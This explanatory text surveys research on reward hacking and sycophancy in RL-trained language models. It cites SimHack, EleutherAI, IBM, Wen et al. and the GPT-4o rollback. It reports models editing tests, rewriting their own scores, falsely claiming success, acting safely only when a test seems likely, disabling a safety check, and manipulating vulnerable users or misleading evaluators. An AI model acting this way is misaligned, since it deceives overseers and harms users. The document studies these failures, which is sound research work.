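### One score for a long attempt

A coding agent may take dozens of steps before the grader returns a single 0 or 1. Working out which steps were responsible for the score is called *credit assignment*. GRPO avoids this problem by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts but becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

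Suppose an agent repairs the leap-year bug properly but also switches off an unrelated safety check that was slowing it down. This is the only one of eight attempts that passes the tests. The tokens that switched off the check get the same +2.65 as the tokens that made the repair. Training has reinforced a bad step because it happened to occur in a successful attempt, even though the agent exploited nothing and the test result was correct.

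Such accidents tend to average out over many attempts. If switching off the check doesn't affect the score, it will occur in failures as well as successes, and training's upward and downward pushes on its probability will roughly cancel. A single group with one success doesn't provide this correction, so training makes everything peculiar to the successful attempt more likely.

Conversely, a failure at the last step also makes the correct reasoning before it less likely, according to *R³L* (2026). An agent that diagnosed the leap-year bug correctly but mistyped the repair would lose 0.38 on the diagnosis as well.

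The length of an attempt can also affect what the model learns. GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt, so a penalty of −0.38 has less effect on each token of a long failure than on each token of a short one. *OR Else* describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects a bias towards longer answers.

Researchers have tried to assign credit more precisely. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returns the model to an intermediate point in an attempt and has it continue several times from there, so any difference in the results must come from what the model did after that point. In the best-performing version of this method, the model picks out the step where a failed attempt went wrong. *R³L* compares two attempts that share a beginning and leaves the shared part out of the update.

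*DeepSeekMath* also tried a process reward, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A bad step can still benefit from later good ones. For example, a step that scores −1 gets an advantage of +1 if it is followed by two steps that score +1 each.

Better credit assignment would help with the agent that switched off the safety check, but it may do harm when the agent cheats. In the calendar program, the edit to the test turned a fail into a pass, so a precise method that still relied on the test result would concentrate the reward on that edit.

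### From the first occurrence to a habit

The grader can score a behaviour only after it occurs. If a behaviour has probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a cheat that occurs once in a thousand attempts, this is about 0.8% in a group of eight attempts and 63% in a thousand. A cheat that occurs once in a million attempts would occur about five times on average in R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, even if training never made it more common.

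The effect compounds after the first occurrence. Suppose the model edits the test in 1% of its attempts, and each update raises the odds of an edit by a fifth. After 20 updates it would edit the test 28% of the time, and after 30 updates, 71%. In real training, early growth can be slower because most groups of attempts will contain no edit. As edits become more common, more groups contain one, and training reinforces them more often.

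Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments that make this growth visible. The company, which sells tools for training AI models, gave a language model with about a billion weights a writing task and secretly added a reward for using a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word. In stories about an ancient forest, these were the results:

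| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Training steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that a rewarded action that is rare at first takes longer to become a habit, but can still become one if its starting probability is above zero.

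In a second set of experiments, the researchers rewarded the word "silver" and varied the difficulty of the model's assigned task. The word took over after 38 steps when the task was practically impossible because the model had to meet nine requirements at once, and after 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model already had full marks. It took longest, 77 steps, when the model could still raise its score by writing better.

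The researchers also tried to block "silver" by requiring that no word contain the letter "v", but this made the visible task harder to improve at, and the model switched to the secret reward sooner. These tests used one small model and an artificial reward. The post gives only one figure for each setting, so differences of a few steps may be due to chance.

RL can spread a behaviour in the same way without any secret reward. In 2019, OpenAI used RL to train GPT-2 to summarise news articles. The share of summary sentences copied word for word from the article rose from 8.3% before RL to 97.5% after, although OpenAI had not written copying into the method. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) offers this explanation: the original model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were accurate, and the labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying.

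### The flipped sign

The result depends completely on the reward number. When the bug described in the first section reversed the reward's sign in the same project, GPT-2 learned to write the sexually explicit text that labellers had rated lowest.

Suppose the reward model gives seven ordinary continuations a score of 0 and one explicit continuation a score of −1. The group formula then gives the explicit text an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. Reversing every score reverses every advantage, so the explicit text gets +2.65. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO rather than GRPO, but a reversed reward has the same effect in PPO.

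OpenAI calls the result "maximally bad output". The labellers could see what the model was writing but had no way to stop the run. OpenAI suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, could have prevented this. That would work when the behaviour is as obvious as this, but an edited test is much easier to overlook.

### When cheating takes over

Several groups have planted loopholes in training tasks to see whether models find them. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four such experiments, which the researchers call "vulnerability games":

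- The model saw harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles, and learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test.
- The model reported whether its own answers were correct. When audits were rare, it learned to claim success regardless.
- The reward for a summary measured how many words it shared with a reference text, and capable models raised the overlap at the expense of quality.
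- The model had to submit code in a data file that also held its score, and it learned to change the score.

In nearly all cases, the models learned to exploit the reward without being told to cheat. In the first two games, they found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and used it more and more. When they wrote summaries, word overlap earned a reward from the start, so they didn't need to find the exploit by chance before it became dominant.

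Learning one exploit could also help a model use or discover others, and a "student" model cheated more after training on the outputs of a "teacher" that had learned to cheat. IBM Research distinguishes these risks from ordinary reward hacking because, it says, they can arise even when the reward is correctly specified. But most definitions of reward hacking include changing one's own score. The researchers planted the loopholes in these experiments, so the results are good evidence that RL finds loopholes within a model's reach, but they do not measure how often ordinary training tasks contain them.

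In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before training begins, how soon a model will start to cheat. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheat. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs, with over 19 million attempts at programming problems. The runs used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights.

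Most of the runs contained the same loophole. The prompt said a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. If the model wrote its own version, the training software ran it, and passing it earned the same reward as passing the real tests. In the remaining runs, the model could get full marks by handling only the examples in the prompt.

The share of attempts that cheated before training did not determine the onset, and some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach the halfway point. This is consistent with Prime Intellect's results, which compared different words under otherwise similar conditions. Deng and colleagues found that the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate (the size of each update) could change the timing, and that the timing also varied between runs with identical settings.

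Two of their findings are consistent with the arithmetic of the eight attempts. More attempts per problem could make cheating start earlier, probably because the model was more likely to come across the cheat. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier cheating than many other orders. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the cheats.

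For each problem, their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheat, and anything else. At every step it draws a batch of simulated attempts, calculates their advantages as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities. A cheat on one problem can raise the probability of cheating on others, because the real model uses the same weights for all of them. The researchers estimated the size of these effects from ten runs of the smaller model and predicted when the larger one would start cheating under eight settings.

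SimHack's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs with the same settings were off by 23.5% on average, which shows how much the onset varies from run to run. Both averages include one setting, with a lower learning rate, where neither method had any error. Cheating probably never reached half of the attempts in that setting, and the researchers record the last step as the onset when that happens. Without that setting, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%.

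The researchers also used SimHack to choose four problem orders that should delay cheating. In real training, cheating began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The method requires earlier runs in the same environment and a detector for the specific cheat, so developers cannot use it to discover a loophole they have not noticed. The main measure of cheating also counts some attempts that solved the problem correctly but included a test function designed to pass bad code.

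Other researchers have found it hard to produce reward hacking at all. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights on them. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, although the researchers tried many variations of the training, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In an example run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of the rise in that measure came from faulty solutions that were not attempts to cheat but passed weak tests.

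EleutherAI then switched to supervised fine-tuning, training several models on 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat but differed greatly in how readily they did so. EleutherAI speculates that this difference explains the slow learning in its RL runs, though it had not yet run the same experiments on GPT-OSS.

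Deng and colleagues also used Qwen3 and saw cheating take over, so the model family cannot be the whole explanation. The tasks may account for much of the difference. In most of SimHack's runs, a single trick worked on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use that trick on every other problem. EleutherAI's models faced many different exploits, so a reward for one would help with another only if the model learned to look for loopholes in general. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to generalise this way.

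Training before RL may also matter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that studies of large RL systems don't show whether cheating starts with RL or is already latent in the model from pretraining and SFT. In its own experiments, cheating learned before RL became catastrophic during RL, even in otherwise weak models.

The earliest cheats may not look like cheating. In a follow-up, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no such word. Later in training, this was true of 16.7% of 192. The researchers describe the early exploits as apparently accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that the checker wrongly accepted. The word search is a crude test, and the model was learning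 from examples rather than rewards. If the same happens in RL, a developer who reads the first rewarded cheat may mistake it for an ordinary coding error.

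## Why human approval rewards some bad answers

In RLHF, people judge a small sample of answers, and a reward model trained on their judgements scores far more answers than anyone could read. A bad answer can get a high score for three reasons. People may be unable to tell that such an answer is bad, they may recognise that it is bad but prefer it anyway, or they may judge well but the reward model may still learn the wrong rule from their choices.

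### From a labeller's choice to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues hired labellers through Scale AI for their 2019 experiments with GPT-2. In the summarisation tasks, a labeller read a news article or Reddit post of up to 500 tokens and picked the best of four summaries. The instructions were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that was not in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons.

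The instructions did not say how to choose between a summary that missed the main point and one that got a detail wrong. People often chose differently. The researchers measured how often two people picked the same option out of four, both for summaries and for a task where labellers chose the happiest continuation of a story:

| Who chose | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
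| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, which conflicts with this table from its appendix.)

Even the researchers, who designed the task, disagreed with each other nearly 40% of the time. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The researchers' figures have a margin of error of about five points, so this is only weak evidence that the labellers shared a habit the researchers lacked.

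Habits that labellers share do more damage than disagreement between them, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Suppose labellers make 10,000 comparisons, each between an answer that sounds confident and one that doesn't. If they were indifferent to tone, the confident answer would win about 50% of the time, with a standard error of half a percentage point. A 56% win rate would therefore be clear evidence that they tend to favour confidence, however much they disagree about individual answers. A reward model trained on these choices will score confident answers higher.

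RL can then enlarge the habit. If training fully maximises the RL objective from the first section, the resulting policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Take two answers that differ only in tone, and let $q$ be the probability that a labeller prefers the confident one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their scores differ by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so RL multiplies the odds of the confident answer by:

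$$e^{\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A slight preference in the data can make a trait much more common in the model's answers. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a 56% preference for a confident tone multiplies the odds of that tone by about 11. If 10% of the old model's answers had a confident tone, about 55% of the new model's would. A 60% preference would multiply the odds by about 58. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training may stop well before the odds change this much, and developers may rescale the scores, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

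### Why labellers liked copied sentences

In the clearest early example, RL on 60,000 four-way human comparisons taught GPT-2 to copy sentences from the texts it was supposed to summarise. This was partly because the labellers had not been told to penalise copying, but that doesn't explain why they preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They chose the RL model's summary over the human one for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. They also preferred an even cruder summary, the text's first three sentences, to the RL model's for 60% of news articles and 55% of Reddit posts.

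The researchers disagreed with the labellers' choices, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suggests that the labellers wanted to work quickly, and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." It inferred this from their choices, since the comparisons did not include their reasons.

The shortcut had some basis. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model for unsupported statements, 29 of the RL model's were accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained by SFT and 6 from the original GPT-2. A labeller who recognised a copied sentence could therefore be fairly sure it was true. But a true sentence can still miss the point of the article, and checking for that takes longer.

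Scale tried to catch careless work by mixing in benchmark questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and it removed freelancers who answered them badly. However, the benchmark summaries came from the original GPT-2. As RL changed the model's style, the other questions began to look different from the benchmarks, so a labeller could in principle have told them apart. Labels also had to come back within about 30 minutes, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor worker's choices before Scale identified that worker.

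The same pool of labellers also judged the finished models, so their approval shows that the models had learned to satisfy them, but not that the models had learned to summarise. Ziegler and colleagues warn about this, and they published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

### When people cannot tell

Sometimes the person judging an answer can't see its flaw, however carefully they check. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk given while she worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) describes a user who asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user, who sees only the reservation, reasonably gives a thumbs-up.

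In other cases the evidence is available, but there isn't enough time to examine it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks whose correct answers they already knew:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
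- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The evaluators earned more for correct decisions. For each task, they judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

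For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated one. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

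RLHF raised approval in all three setups but barely improved correctness:

| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from untimed judges | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

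The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the increase. When the reward came from untimed judges, evaluators gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

After RLHF, the reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Before RLHF, it sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and their logical errors were subtler. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Incorrect programs could then pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed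 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues considered several other explanations. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they did not put in less effort. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setup, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flaw was in the reward rather than in RL itself.

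Developers might not notice such a change by reading a few samples, because the answers would mislead them too. The researchers also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. Similar detectors had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

These experiments used models with about 7 billion weights, which are now old and small, so the results don't show how often a current assistant misleads people. The time limits were also strict, though the researchers point out that people who rate chatbots online often spend only a minute or so.

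### When people prefer the bad answer

*Sycophancy* means seeking a person's approval in ways the developers don't want, such as agreeing with a false belief or praising weak work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

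To test whether human preferences contributed, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. This model predicted the choices about as well as a reward model with 52 billion weights.

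Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, which roughly corresponds to the 56% preference in the earlier calculation. People also favoured truthful answers, which counted against agreeing with a user who was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

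Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves and had no internet access, so when they chose an answer that endorsed a misconception, they had probably failed to recognise the error rather than been pleased by the agreement. Sycophancy can therefore earn approval from people who can't tell that an answer is wrong, as well as from people who like being told they are right.

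During Claude 2's RL training, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes, but RL did not increase every kind of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before RL began, so pretraining and SFT probably also contributed.

Those assistants are long out of date, and agreement isn't always a fault, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore examined whether people favour agreement when it is inappropriate. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer validated it. On examples that people had also labelled, the grader matched the majority verdict 92% of the time.

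The researchers applied it to three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had made the request themselves, while Chatbot Arena used votes from real users. For Community Alignment, a dataset about differences in values, annotators in five countries made the choices. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more validating one than the less validating one, in percentage points:

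| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation was weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference was for validating claims that deserved agreement. This counts against the simple theory that people teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users clearly favoured validation when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference is partly due to who is judging and what task they are given. They also found a source of sycophancy outside training, since placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate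 agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### When the user is the grader

Users who rate a conversation are judging answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used RL to train models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

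RL can produce this split because a policy can give the same action different probabilities in different contexts. Training can reinforce manipulation in conversations with signs of vulnerability and discourage it elsewhere. The change would be hard to see in average approval. If manipulation raised approval from 50% to 100% among the vulnerable 2% of users, overall approval would rise by only one percentage point, and a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Since the users were simulated, the study shows what RL can learn from such feedback, but not how many real people would reward manipulation.

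Six months later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model had learned partly from real users' ratings. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

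OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If user ratings have weight $w$ in the total and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, training favours the flattering answer only when $2w > 1-w$, or when $w$ exceeds one third. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so we can't say how much of the problem the ratings caused on their own.

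The same preference then helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

### When the reward model learns the wrong rule

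A reward model can also go wrong when people judge well. If several rules fit people's choices on the labelled answers, the model may learn one that fails on other answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility for agreement with users. Labellers who see mostly valid claims will rightly prefer answers that confirm them. The reward model could then learn that agreement is good in general, and reward it when the user is wrong.

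The problem gets worse as the policy changes, because its new answers may look unlike anything the labellers judged. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting 60,000 labels. In one, labellers judged only summaries from the original GPT-2. In the other, they also judged summaries from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained the second way 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. The table lists 65% for news articles.

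Both policies used the same number of labels, so the policy trained on fresh data probably did better because labellers had judged the kinds of summary it was currently producing. The policy trained on old data often wrote inaccurate summaries, which its reward model had apparently failed to penalise. But results varied considerably between training runs, and the same labellers who rewarded copying also judged this comparison. Collecting fresh data also required fast turnaround, which made careless labelling hard to catch.

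After OpenAI launched GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for a playful, nerdy style. It found that in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher on this reward than other answers to the same tasks. Mentioning goblins had become a way to earn a reward that the developers had meant for playfulness.

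The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it used for SFT on GPT‑5.5. This suggests a loop in which RL made the words more common, some of the resulting answers became SFT examples, and SFT made the words more common still. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also spread.

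OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT‑5.5 had already started training by then. In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI instructed the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported.

OpenAI's account does not explain why the reward favored goblins. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the reward a reward model, but OpenAI says only "reward signal" and does not mention human labels. The reward may have reflected an accidental association between goblins and playful writing, or a real preference, since a single mention of a goblin can be charming. If the preference was real, every individual judgement could have been reasonable,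 and the fault would appear only when thousands of answers used the same joke.

### What more careful labelling would fix

More careful labelling would probably have reduced the copying in 2019. The labellers had the source text and could have checked whether a summary covered its main points. Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for their mixed results and planned to collect labels in batches, which would leave time to check them before training. They also suggested asking labellers to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction instead of only picking the best summary. Two people may disagree about which of two problems is worse but still agree that both exist.

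Taking more care helps less when people cannot tell that an answer is wrong. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models had learned from judges who had no time limit, yet evaluators still approved 65.1% of the wrong answers after training. Those judges may have made mistakes despite the extra time, or the reward model may have learned the wrong rule from their judgments. Labellers who cannot recognise a wrong answer need better evidence or assistance, which some of the remedies discussed later aim to provide. The restaurant customer could not discover the theft by reading the confirmation more carefully, and would need to see the booking system's records.

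Judging answers more carefully also won't change what people like. Someone who enjoys flattery can read two answers thoroughly and still choose the flattering one, and adding more people with the same taste only makes the reward model favour flattery more consistently. Developers can instead change who judges the answers, what they are asked to judge, or how much weight their judgments get. The results from Community Alignment suggest that the choice of annotators and task may matter, though the three datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. After the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users in a trial approved.

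When the reward model has learned the wrong rule, developers need different comparisons more than more careful ones. If nearly every agreeable answer in the data is also correct, even perfect labels cannot show whether people value agreement or correctness. Comparing a polite correction with a warm endorsement of a false claim can show which they value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how many comparisons of each kind a dataset contains and rebalancing it before training. Comparing equally playful answers with and without goblins could similarly show whether people value the goblins themselves. But someone would have to judge a large set of answers together to learn when goblins appear too often.

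## Why automatic tests and AI graders reward cheating

Automatic tests can reward cheating because they check only what their authors thought to include. Tests are an attractive source of rewards because, unlike human approval, they aren't affected by flattery and they give the same program the same result every time. But this consistency also means that a wrong program that passes once will pass on every attempt. AI graders can check more, but models learn to exploit them too.

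### From a repaired program to a training task

Many coding tasks come from a repair that a software project has already accepted, and the model earns its reward by passing the tests that came with it. The project's programmers wrote those tests for that one repair, which they could also read and discuss. Training uses the same tests to grade thousands of other repairs that nobody reads.

Developers also create tasks artificially. For *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team inserted bugs into working software and generated a written description of each one. The team kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it and passed once it was removed. This produced about 800,000 tasks. For tasks based on real repairs, an AI agent built the software environment and the script that decides whether a solution passes. This agent also took shortcuts, so the team had to filter out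 scripts that did not really check anything.

The instruction can fail to convey what the developers want, and the tests can check the wrong things or leave things out. Some of the instructions the Qwen Team examined for *The Verification Horizon* were only a few words long, and others relied on private discussions the model could not read. Some tests had nothing to do with the instruction, like those for the physics library mentioned earlier. Others required the exact spelling mistakes in the original programmer's text, so a model that spelled the words correctly would fail. Even good tests usually check only the finished files, so they miss copying.

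The team built an AI reviewer to find faulty tasks and tested it on tasks that people had labelled. On a 100-point measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, its best version scored about 91 for judging whether the instruction was clear and about 81 for judging whether the tests matched the instruction. The second judgment is harder because the reviewer has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

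Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved, so developers may mistake a broken task for a hard one. Broken tasks also favour cheating. If the tests check for something that isn't in the instruction, honest attempts will nearly always fail, and the only attempt that passes may be one where the model found the tests or the original fix. In a group of eight attempts, that single pass would get the +2.65 advantage calculated earlier.

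### How a 2% error rate can corrupt a quarter of the rewards

Even a grader that passes every good attempt and only 2% of bad ones can give a large share of its rewards to bad attempts if the model rarely succeeds honestly.

On a hard task, 50 out of 1,000 attempts might be good. All 50 pass, and so do 19 of the 950 bad ones. Of the 69 rewards, 19 go to bad attempts, which is 27.5%. If half the attempts are good, 500 good and 10 bad ones pass, so bad attempts get about 2% of the rewards. In general, if a share $s$ of attempts is good and the grader passes a share $f$ of the bad ones, then:

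$$\text{share of rewards going to bad attempts}=\frac{f(1-s)}{s+f(1-s)}$$

| Good attempts | Grader passes 2% of bad attempts | Grader passes 10% of bad attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 9.1% |

Developers cannot avoid corrupted rewards by training only on easy tasks, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass. The tasks it can learn the most from are also the ones where a small rate of grading errors corrupts the most rewards.

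The share falls as the model gets better at the task, but only if $f$ stays the same. Training reinforces the 19 bad passes as well as the 50 good ones, so the model may produce more of the bad attempts that the grader accepts. A grader that passed 2% of bad attempts at the start of training could pass a much larger percentage later, even if the grader doesn't change.

Public test suites contain such errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two collections of coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These figures count tasks rather than attempts, so they cannot serve as $f$ in the formula. A task is included even if models hardly ever write the wrong solution it accepts.

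### Random errors and repeated errors

Some experiments suggest that grading errors matter much less than this arithmetic implies. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on short programming problems and added random errors to its rewards. The average result stayed within one percentage point of the result without added errors at error rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses, and the paper does not claim that these rates are safe in general.

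A short calculation shows why a model can learn despite random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a grader by two error rates: the false-positive rate $f$, and the false-negative rate, here $g$, at which it rejects correct solutions. If the errors are random, a good attempt earns $1-g$ on average and a bad one earns $f$, so good attempts come out ahead by:

$$(1-g)-f$$

Suppose a grader scores good attempts 1 and bad ones 0, but reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. Good attempts then average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but training still pushes the model toward good attempts, and the errors largely cancel out over many attempts.

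A weak test suite makes a different kind of error. If it accepts a particular wrong program once, it accepts that program every time, so the program earns an average reward of 1, the same as a correct solution. More training does not average this error away, even if the suite's overall error rate is tiny.

To test what such errors do in practice, Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming problems. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang chose the main analyses in advance and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

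The weaker tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong. The rest included cases where a test suite was at fault. For two other model families, the share of definitely wrong programs was 45% and 63%.

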